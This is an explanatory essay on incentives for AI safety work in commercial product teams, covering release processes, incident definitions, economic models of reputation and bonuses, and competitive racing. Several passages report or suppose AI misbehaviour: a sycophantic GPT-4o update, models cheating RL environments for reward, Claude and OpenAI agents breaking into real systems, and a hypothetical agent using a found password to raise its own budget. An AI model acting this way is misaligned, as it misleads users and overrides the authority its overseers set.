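# Incentives for AI safety work inside commercial product teams

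## Who does safety work in an AI company, and what a safety incident is

Safety work in an AI company means keeping an AI system from harming people or acting beyond its authority, and putting things right when that fails. Safety specialists, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems, do part of this work. Much of the rest falls to the product team, made up of the engineers, product managers and designers who build, release and run an AI product. For example, an engineer chooses which files an AI assistant may open, and a product manager, who decides what the product should do and what the team builds next, also decides whether to delay a launch to fix a known flaw or fix it later. How careful they are depends partly on their incentives, meaning what they stand to gain or lose by taking care.

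### From training to release

Many people work on an AI model before it reaches the public. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in some detail the steps that version went through before its release.

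Training comes first, and researchers and research engineers do most of it. They start with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. For the April update, OpenAI's staff added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was also a safety decision, though it looked like product tuning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

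Anthropic trains its Claude models in reinforcement learning environments (simulated jobs with a score at the end), some of which let a model collect the reward by cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asked the owners of those environments in April 2026 to test and fix them, while its quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared software. Staff flagged problems in over 10% of the environments then in use. Anthropic also found that human reviewers, who must accept an automated monitor's warning before the fault is repaired, had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms.

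Security staff control access to a model and limit what the model itself can reach. This work now starts well before release because a capable model can do damage during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which the most serious alerts during training page safety, security and research staff together.

OpenAI next runs automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced model designers also spend time using the candidate model to judge how it feels. Safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch, mostly test for direct harm by malicious users. Red teams attack the most advanced models to find out what they will do wrong. Finally, a small number of users get the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic.

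Product managers shape what these tests look for. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) describes them as turning abstract policy goals into product requirements. For example, if the policy is that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm, the requirements would set out which conversations should bring up a helpline number, which tests the model must pass, and which engineer is responsible for each.

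Someone then has to decide whether to launch. The April update did well in automated evaluations and A/B users liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. Unusually, Anthropic's 2025 policy made a named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the officer is one of the decision-makers or an independent check on them.

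After release, engineers run and monitor the model. OpenAI's staff completed the rollout on a Friday and monitored usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Trust and safety staff detect and respond to abuse of the product, including exploitation, fraud and self-harm content, under rules that policy and legal teams write, as *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) explains. Their jobs overlap with those of responsible AI (RAI) staff, who work on fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. According to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), trust and safety used to mean reacting after harm had occurred, but is now moving towards the design of the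 system itself.

Even more teams get involved when something goes badly wrong. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI listed research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams among those that coordinate on a response.

This later work is still necessary even when testing before release is good. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended).

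The division of safety work between specialists and other staff keeps changing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. The earlier studies mostly describe individual advocates who improvised, while later ones report dedicated posts, including responsible AI engineers and designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. These posts are not very secure. *Building and Governing AI Systems* notes that several companies dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Companies also move product staff into related work, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it temporarily shifted roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that many of its safety goals need large efforts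 across the whole company, so even a firm with many specialists needs other staff to do some of the work.

### What counts as a safety incident

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the authority people gave it. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not.

A pharmacy's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and she ends up in hospital. If the pharmacist had caught the error at the counter, it would have been a near miss.

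A fraudster asks a writing assistant for messages that imitate a bank, and forty people lose their savings. This is a misuse failure, because the model did what its user wanted and the company's safeguards did not stop it. If staff had closed the account before any message went out, it would have been a near miss.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools. An agent asked to book a trip within a budget might find a manager's password in a shared file, log in and approve a larger budget for itself. This would be an incident because the agent exceeded its authority, even if the manager would have agreed to the increase and nobody was worse off. If a monitor stopped the agent after it planned the login but before it tried, that would be a near miss.

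Others define these terms differently. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and call incidents that hurt someone "harm events". They note that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Its *Name it to tame it* calls an event that is only potentially harmful a "hazard". The travel agent's login would probably be a hazard under that wording, unless it broke a law that protects somebody's rights.

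The legal term in the State of California's *SB 53* (2025) is far narrower. A "critical safety incident" there means one of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single event of certain kinds;
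- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The pharmacy customer's hospitalization is an incident under the OECD's definition but not under this list. A company could truthfully report a year without a critical safety incident even if it had hurt many customers, so any count of incidents needs to come with the definition used.

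In an outage, a service stops working or becomes too slow to use. Engineers usually notice quickly because requests fail and error counts climb. A safety incident, by contrast, can happen while every server is running and users are happy. For example, ChatGPT stayed up during the sycophantic GPT-4o incident, and test users had liked the new version. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog post, compares OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem (a written review of what happened, why, and what will change), except that the incident was a personality bug. The categories can overlap. If a clinic relies on an AI system to sort urgent cases, an outage may harm patients. But a team that is very good at keeping a service running may have no way to notice that it gives bad advice, because a dashboard that counts failed requests will not detect flattery.

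### What moves an employee, and what moves a company

For an employee, the obvious incentives are pay and promotion. Workload matters too, because a careful review takes extra hours this week, but skipping it may mean working a weekend later. Employees also care what their colleagues think of them, and colleagues may admire someone for finding a flaw or resent them for delaying a launch. Conscience is another incentive, since most people don't want to hurt anybody, even if their manager would never find out.

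In a company, only the staff and owners have consciences. The company's incentives are revenue, reputation and legal exposure, meaning the fines, lawsuits and restrictions it might face.

An employee's interests can conflict with the company's. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw just before a launch, and it has a 1 in 50 chance of causing harm that would cost the company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss is $200,000. A repair would delay the launch by two weeks and cost $100,000 in sales, so the company does better, on average, if she repairs the flaw. But her bonus depends on launching this quarter. If she makes the repair, she loses the bonus, and nobody sees the harm she prevented. If she keeps quiet, there is a 98% chance that nothing goes wrong.

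If the delay instead costs $400,000, the company gains by shipping, but an engineer who would have to answer the alerts at night, or who keeps thinking about the customer, may still want to delay. Employees can have weaker or stronger reasons for care than their employer. The company's calculation also leaves out any harm to people who will never sue it or buy from it.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found incentives both for and against responsible AI (RAI) work. Many practitioners reported pushback from leadership when RAI work would cost money or delay a launch. Some said that colleagues avoided such work and chose projects with more resources. In some firms, though, managers judged performance partly on good documentation, and people kept documenting even though it was laborious. Practitioners sought leadership's support by appealing to long-term profit and reputation, customer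 demand and regulation, which are the company's incentives rather than their own. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is good evidence of how practitioners describe their situation, but weaker evidence of how much any one incentive changes what they do.

### Where formal rules come in

Formal safety governance is the set of written policies, thresholds, review bodies, audits and laws that assign authority over safety decisions, so these decisions need not depend on who is on the team. A release gate, for instance, is a check that a model or product must pass before release. A safety threshold is a level of measured capability or risk at which company policy requires set safeguards. For example, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant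 stronger safeguards during development and before release. California law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also requires frontier developers of any size to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

People who study or run AI companies disagree about how much formal oversight is necessary, because they disagree about how much safety work product teams would do if nobody required it. Some think that customers, reputation and the consequences of a bad release already give teams good reason to be careful. Others think that people in these companies are rewarded for shipping products. Advocates of formal governance would rather not depend on either view being right, and want the decision made by someone with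 the authority to refuse a release. How teams would behave without requirements is hard to observe directly because some rules are nearly always present.

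## The case that commercial incentives make product teams careful

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, argues that safe AI sells, and that a company that proves this forces its competitors to become safer too. She made the argument in January 2026 on a podcast from the investment firm Sixth Street, *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. Anthropic had built guardrails into Claude, including Constitutional AI, a method that trains the model on a written set of ethical principles. Businesses told Anthropic that they were choosing Claude because of the guardrails, and competitors then had to offer something similar. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Only the first company has to care about safety for its own sake, since the others follow to keep their customers.

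In a talk at Stanford's business school, McDowell (2026) explained that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are risk-averse. None of them wants a model that makes up more facts or produces harmful answers. She said that safety and revenue had been completely aligned until fairly recently.

Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this depends on who the customers are. According to *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), he believes consumer companies tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits his argument quite well. Test users liked the flattery, but a bank would presumably object to an assistant that praised every loan application.

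### What buyers say they pay for

The best testimony from the buyers' side comes from Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce. He told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support this view. Johnston isn't neutral, since Salesforce is a partner of Anthropic, but the customers he describes had no need to flatter either company.

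Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's Americas operation and used to run its sales, says many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. They ask whether it follows instructions and how often it makes things up. These questions are mostly about reliability, which overlaps with safety but isn't identical to it. A made-up drug dose is a failure of both. But a model that helps a fraudster write convincing emails may be perfectly reliable, and a buyer who tested it on office work would never notice the problem. Buyers therefore have good reason to pay for safety that protects them, but much less reason to pay for safety that protects other people.

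Other buyers gave Kahn different reasons. David Kossnick, head of AI products at the design software company Figma, chose Claude for a new product because it wrote good code. Microsoft moved some of its office software to Claude because it was better with spreadsheets and presentations. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, said that a product built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive. Kahn thinks Claude wins customers largely because it performs better at tasks that businesses care about. Even Daniela Amodei started by talking about how capable Claude was when the podcast's host asked her whether a particular kind of company was choosing Anthropic.

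Anthropic's growth is weak evidence of how much safety is worth. The company told Kahn that it had more than 300,000 business customers, and that the number on pace to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in a year. But Claude was both safer and better at coding over that period, and nobody has separated the two effects. From the testimony, I think safety gets a company onto the shortlist in cautious industries, and performance and price mostly decide what happens after that.

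Talking about safety can also backfire. Fortune (2026) suggested in August that Dario Amodei's safety-first message had reassured corporate buyers, but that his constant warnings about AI might partly explain why people distrust it.

### Why a seller would keep its promises

Economists have a general theory of when a good reputation is worth protecting. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a company would keep a promise about quality that no court could enforce. They assumed that managers value only wealth, not honesty, so any good behaviour in their model must come from self-interest.

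Klein and Leffler show that the threat of losing customers keeps a seller honest only if the seller charges more than it costs to make a good product. They consider buyers who can't judge quality before they buy. A seller who has promised high quality can cheat by making something cheaper and charging the same price. After one purchase the buyers discover the truth and tell everyone, and the seller never makes another high-priced sale. But if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest seller earns nothing extra and loses nothing when its customers leave, so it will cheat. A price premium gives the seller a reason to stay honest, because cheating would lose it future profits.

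This stream has to be worth more than the gain from cheating once. Let H be the honest seller's extra profit in each period, C the cheat's profit in the one period before buyers find out, and r the interest rate per period. Honesty pays if

H / r > C / (1 + r)

For example, if a company earns an extra $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5%, those future profits are worth $200 million today. Cheating pays only if it brings in more than $210 million in a single year. At an interest rate of 20%, the future profits are worth $50 million, and cheating pays if it brings in more than $60 million. A company that badly needs money now, or doubts it will be around in ten years, is in the second situation.

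An AI company can face the same tradeoff without committing fraud. If it releases a model with less testing than its customers assume, it saves money now but risks future sales.

The theory needs several conditions, and AI companies meet some of them better than others.

Customers must come back often for this incentive to work. If they buy only once every five years, the interest rate per period is about 28%, and cheating pays once it earns roughly 4.6 times the honest profit for that period, compared with 21 times if they buy every year. AI companies meet this condition well, because businesses use the models every day and some, like Microsoft, have switched suppliers.

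This incentive also depends on the company charging a premium that it could lose. Kahn found that rivals' models were considerably cheaper than Claude in late 2025, and that most businesses would pay more for a slight advantage in accuracy, but he thought this might change as the models became more alike. If it does, Anthropic will have less to lose by disappointing its customers. Anthropic was also spending far more than it earned at the time, so the profits at stake were ones it hoped to make later.

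A price premium deters a company from cheating on quality only if the company can't expand its output too cheaply. Klein and Leffler's extreme example is money, which costs almost nothing to print, so no premium could make a private issuer trustworthy. Software is also cheap to copy, but running a large AI model takes a lot of expensive computer chips, which limits how quickly a company can profit from carelessness.

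Above all, buyers must be able to detect bad quality. They can do this easily if a chatbot gives wrong answers every day. But suppose a model leaks private data in one conversation out of every million. A customer with 10,000 conversations a year has about a 1% chance of having a leak that year. Across 300,000 such customers there would be around 3,000 leaks a year, so they could find the fault together, but only if the victims noticed and told the others. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that sellers gain more from cheating when buyers communicate badly or forget, and that the premium then has to be larger.

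Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They agree that companies have market reasons to be responsible, because customers who want safe products will avoid unsafe ones or pay less for them, and a bad release can damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits or burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should take all this into account. They point out that drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, yet don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They attribute this to liability, regulation and market forces, which together make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

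However, they think these incentives are weaker in AI, partly because the information is so poor. Customers can't evaluate a complex model for themselves, just as they can't evaluate the software in an aircraft. They could wait and see which models fail after release, but by then somebody may have been badly hurt. The companies also find it hard to measure how dangerous their systems are, and one that is overconfident will spend too little on safety even if it fully intends to protect its reputation. (Askell and colleagues also worry about competition and about harm to people who aren't customers, which later sections take up.)

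Buyers may now be getting more careful. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, interviewed executives at companies that sell and install business technology, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents getting out of control. The executives said businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will be enough. Some of them sell security products and so have an interest in saying this, but it is roughly what the theory predicts when bad news becomes public. Their comments also suggest that many buyers had been trusting the safeguards without checking them.

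### Which pressures reach the engineer

The theory treats a company as one person, but engineers and product managers decide how carefully to build the product. Klein and Leffler discuss a similar problem with shops. The brewer Coors sold unpasteurised beer, which had to stay cold. A shop that spent less on refrigeration would keep the savings, while Coors would lose the customers. Coors appears to have restricted competition among its distributors and shops so that each earned enough from the beer to want to look after it.

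An engineer is a bit like the shopkeeper, because she affects the quality of a product whose brand she doesn't own. Her employer can check her work, pay her more than she could earn elsewhere, or give her shares. Shares alone are a weak incentive in a large company. If she owns 0.001% of it, her part of a $100 million loss is $1,000.

Lost trust therefore hurts mainly the company. Executives may feel it quite strongly, especially in a firm with many products. Klein and Leffler note that if customers react to one bad product by avoiding the whole range, the firm also risks losing sales of everything else it makes. An engineer on the product will feel this if her managers pass the pressure on, or if everyone knows that the faulty feature was hers.

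The risk of losing a contract can make a product team careful about a specific problem. A hospital, for example, might refuse to sign until an AI company shows that patient records stay out of its training data. The product manager has a revenue target, so she cares about this immediately, and an engineer gets a task with a deadline. This probably affects what engineers work on more than a general fear of losing trust does, but only for problems that customers think to ask about.

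A company can face enormous legal liability. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and Kahn says it might have gone bankrupt if it had lost in court. The case concerned copyright rather than safety, but a court could also hold a company liable for other harms. The engineers involved wouldn't normally pay any of the damages or settlement. They are more likely to encounter the law as an extra review or a rule about which data they may use.

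Fixing a safety failure can take time from a product team's own projects. Suppose six people have 13 weeks to build three new features, and a data leak occupies four of them for five weeks. The team loses about a quarter of its time and will probably have to drop a feature. That gives its members a selfish reason to prevent the leak if they expect to clean it up themselves, but often someone else will do it. The product engineers whom Anthropic reassigned to security and related work in 2026 presumably had to put their own projects aside, whether or not they had contributed to the problems they were sent to fix.

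Difficulty hiring is a problem for both the company and managers with open positions. On the podcast, Daniela Amodei gives the example of Anthropic's team for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. She says candidates told Anthropic's competitors they would be more interested in working there if they had such a team too, and the competitors then started their own. This is her account of other companies' job interviews, and it concerns researchers, who may care more about such teams than the average product engineer does. But scarcity also helps current employees, because an engineer who would be hard to replace can object to a risky launch without much fear of losing her job.

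Pride in the product starts with the individual and affects the company only through what she does. It gives her a reason to fix flaws that no customer or manager would ever notice. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as though they cared only about profit, but say they don't find this plausible, because people run, fund and staff companies. They argue that motives other than profit will rarely push against responsible development. This may be too optimistic, because an engineer who is proud of a clever feature can be impatient with a colleague who wants to test it for another month.

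### Whether to delay a release

A company must often decide whether to release a product now or delay it for more testing. Suppose the delay would cost $2 million in lost sales, and the testing would cut the chance of a $100 million incident from 4% to 1%. The expected loss from an incident would fall from $4 million to $1 million. That $3 million reduction is more than the delay would cost, so the company waits.

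The $100 million could come from lost business as well as from fines and lawsuits. A company whose future profits are worth $200 million would lose that much if an incident permanently drove away half of its customers. Protecting a good reputation can therefore make a delay worthwhile even when no court is involved.

The answer is sensitive to the 4%, which is an estimate. Everything else in the table stays the same, including the 1% chance that remains after the delay.

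| Estimated chance of an incident if the company releases now | Expected saving from the delay | Saving minus the $2 million cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 million | $7 million | Wait |
| 4% | $3 million | $1 million | Wait |
| 3% | $2 million | $0 | Either |
| 2% | $1 million | −$1 million | Release |

A team that puts the chance of an incident at 2% will release the product, and a team that puts it at 4% will hold it back, although both are following the company's interests. Getting through 25 similar releases without an incident is only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the chance of doing so is 60% if the true risk per release is 2% and still 36% if it is 4%. For a new kind of failure, as sycophancy was for OpenAI's launch tests, the team may have no estimate.

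The other figures are also uncertain. Askell and colleagues cite research arguing that latecomers often do better, partly because they can learn from the first company's work. Being first to market may therefore be worth less than a team thinks, which would make the delay cheaper. But they also note that a company can't lose more than it can pay. If the company in the example had only $50 million to lose, the delay would save it $1.5 million on average, and it would release without waiting.

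Daniela Amodei told her Stanford audience that the tension between safety and business is now about timing. Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class model from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and wanted others to patch their systems first. She said that customers would have loved to have the model and that refusing them was uncomfortable. She attributed the decision to Anthropic's mission rather than to what the market would reward, so in this case a company waited despite customer demand. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that her brother, while at OpenAI, became concerned that market incentives could undermine safety. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this even harder, which suggests that customers don't pay for all of that work.

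## The case that commercial incentives reward shipping over safety

Critics often argue that AI companies pay for safety when it is cheap or helps sell the product, but drop it when it would delay a release. Even careful, well-meaning engineers may ship too early if their managers reward shipping, competitors won't wait, and people outside the company would bear most of the harm.

### What insiders said

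Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Leike had led the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control future systems smarter than humans, with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had announced his own departure a couple of days before Leike resigned.

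Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in the previous few months and that its research was getting harder to do, according to NBC Los Angeles. Safety research competes with commercial work for computing power, because a chip running a safety experiment can't also train the next model or serve a paying customer. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, about a year after announcing it.

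Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that OpenAI had been laying the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely and that its staff had done a great deal of work to make GPT-4 safe, according to the technology news site Silicon Republic. Both sides could be right, since a company can test each launch thoroughly and still neglect research that will only matter several models later. Leike was competing for the budget, so it isn't surprising that he thought his team deserved more. But he gave up a senior job over the disagreement, which makes his complaint more credible.

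In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter says that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that specially designed forms of corporate governance wouldn't be enough to change this. OpenAI, for example, was controlled by a non-profit board, which fired CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was soon back in charge.

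The signatories argued that the companies know far more about the risks than outsiders do and have little obligation to share what they know. Employees could warn the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories didn't involve breaking the law. They asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

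They also asked companies not to interfere with critics' vested pay. A few weeks earlier, Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's documents for departing staff contained a provision about cancelling their equity. He said he hadn't known about it and that it should never have been there. Even if the company never used such a clause, an engineer with $2 million in shares would think hard before telling a journalist that a launch was unsafe.

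The letter is mainly about oversight, but it weakens the argument that reputation keeps companies careful. In Klein and Leffler's theory, sellers stay honest because buyers find out about bad quality and tell each other. If the people who know about a flaw can't talk about it, a company can ship the product and keep its good reputation for longer.

### When safety work serves the product

Some critics object to the safety work itself. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products. A model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell as well as to control. Ellen adds that a reputation for safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers, and that managers can move safety staff to other work whenever they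 like.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours replied that working at these companies, even in jobs outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Another reader argued that a company can easily dismiss a safety specialist who warns of danger, because warning is the specialist's job, but that a worried engineer is harder to dismiss.

The overlap between safety and sales isn't a problem in itself, because a company has a reason to make a repair that both protects people and attracts customers. This is roughly what Daniela Amodei hopes for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Hallucinations put customers off, so the first company to eliminate them would have a large advantage, and competition should make companies work hard on the problem.

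The criticism is stronger for safety work that doesn't improve the product. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points to evidence that companies are integrating their research teams more tightly with product teams and keeping more of their findings internal. It also argues that the commercial race favours making products engaging over considering their wider effects on society. A researcher who shares a product team's deadlines will probably spend more time on problems that affect the next release. This could still help users if the problem is a leak of their data, but it won't help much with a danger two years away.

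### Why effort goes to what a manager can see

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* how a bonus can make an employee do worse work. Their first example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drill the basic skills that the tests measure and neglect things they don't, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating. Similarly, factory workers who are paid for each item may make more items of lower quality, or stop looking after the machines.

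In a simple version of their model, an engineer divides her effort between features and safety. Her manager can't see the effort itself, only a noisy measure of each, x₁ for features and x₂ for safety. He pays her

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed salary, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each unit of measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the personal cost of working depends only on total effort, so an hour on safety is as tiring as an hour on features. The engineer therefore works on whichever has the higher reward. If the manager raises α₁ alone, some of the extra feature work comes out of the time she would have spent on safety.

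To get both feature work and safety work from an employee, a manager has to keep the rewards for the two equal. But a large reward for a noisy measure makes part of her pay depend on luck, and if she dislikes risk, the company has to pay her extra to accept it. The harder it is to measure safety, the smaller both rewards should be. If nobody can measure safety, the best contract may be a fixed salary with no bonus for features, as long as she would still do a reasonable amount of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why so many employees receive fixed pay even when part of their output is easy to count.

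Suppose that an hour of feature work earns an engineer 1 credit towards her next promotion. An hour of safety work is worth 3 credits to the company, and her manager would award all 3 if he noticed it. But he notices only 20% of the time, because successful prevention leaves nothing to look at. On average she gets

3 × 0.2 = 0.6 credits

for an hour of safety work, so she builds features instead. If p is the chance that he notices, safety work pays better only if

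3p > 1

which means that he has to notice it more than a third of the time.

Over a 40-hour week, she earns 40 credits if she works only on features. If she spends 10 of those hours on safety, she can expect to earn 36, although her week's work is worth 60 to the company. On average, she loses 4 credits by creating 20 credits' worth of extra value for the company.

A bonus for launches makes this worse. If it raises feature work to 1.5 credits an hour, her manager has to notice safety work more than half the time for it to earn her more than feature work. He could award more for the safety work he notices, but if he notices only 20% of it, he would have to offer over 7.5 credits an hour, and she would still earn nothing for most of it.

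The 20% figure is invented, and the real one surely varies a lot between teams. A later section covers what practitioners say about promotion. The example also leaves out conscience. If an hour of safety work gives her satisfaction worth half a credit, the hour is worth 1.1 credits to her in total, so she does it. A company can therefore get a lot of safety work out of people it doesn't reward for it, although it may lose them to an employer that does.

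Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the work. One employee takes the tasks that are easy to measure and gets strong bonuses, while another takes the tasks that are hard to measure and gets a steadier salary. AI companies do something similar when they hire safety specialists. This works well if the tasks are separate, as when a factory has a mechanic for its machines. But an engineer who chooses which files an AI assistant may open is doing feature work and safety work in the same decision. The specialists also need computing power and time before each launch. Hiring them moves part of the conflict from how engineers spend their time to how the company sets its budget, where Leike thought safety was losing.

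A company can also restrict the work that competes with safety, rather than rewarding safety more. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect employers to rely on such restrictions when performance is hard to measure. If a feature can't launch until a reviewer approves it, an engineer can't earn credit for a launch by skipping the review.

### Harm that the company doesn't pay for

Even a company that measured its employees' work perfectly would reward them for serving its own interests. Some of the harm from a bad release may fall on people outside the company as an external cost.

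Suppose a delay would cost a company $20 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The company can lose at most $1 billion, because that is all it has.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected saving from the delay | $50 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the delay | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net gain from waiting | $30 million | −$15 million |

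The company ships even though society would gain from the delay. Its managers may have estimated the risk correctly and weighed it carefully, but they would wait only if the company stood to lose at least $4 billion.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it doesn't have enough assets to compensate its victims. Trout reports strong evidence that being judgment-proof affects how carefully companies manage environmental risks, but concludes, with some surprise, that it isn't the main problem for the largest AI developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so a $20 billion judgment was very unlikely to bankrupt them. It could plausibly have bankrupted many start-ups, although OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. Both have grown enormously since, so the $1 billion limit in the example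 is more realistic for a small developer than for either of them.

A rich company can still escape much of the cost of the harm it causes. If agents from several developers interact and cause a financial crash, a court may be unable to decide who caused it. The government may rescue a company it considers too important to fail. Managers may also leave before anything goes wrong. Trout cites research on dangerous technologies which finds that managers stay in their jobs for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, so it is hard to get them to prioritise very rare accidents.

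The market also creates less pressure for safety when a product harms people who aren't customers, because they can't respond by buying less. For example, the owner of a computer system that Claude broke into during the 2026 security tests may never have bought anything from Anthropic. Trout finds that liability provides more of the incentive for safety in these cases, because the market provides so little.

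### What competition adds

Competition can make a company ship early even when it would bear enough of the cost of an incident to otherwise prefer waiting. Suppose that waiting would cost each of two companies $20 million in delayed sales but save it $30 million in expected losses from an incident. If only one waits, it also loses $60 million of business to its rival. The table shows one company's gain or loss compared with both shipping now.

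| | Rival waits | Rival ships now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | +$10 million | −$50 million |
| Company ships now | +$60 million | $0 |

Each company does better by shipping, whether or not its rival ships. So both ship and gain nothing, although each would be $10 million better off if both waited. A promise to wait wouldn't help much unless somebody could enforce it, because each company would gain $50 million by breaking it.

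Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that week, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Fortune (2025) quoted a post by Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches at OpenAI, saying that the faster the companies race, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment in time.

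These statements could be convenient for the companies, since a firm that blames the race doesn't have to explain its own decisions. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers to look at what the companies' lobbyists do. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Companies do sometimes slow down without an agreement. OpenAI paused parts of its model development, but only after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

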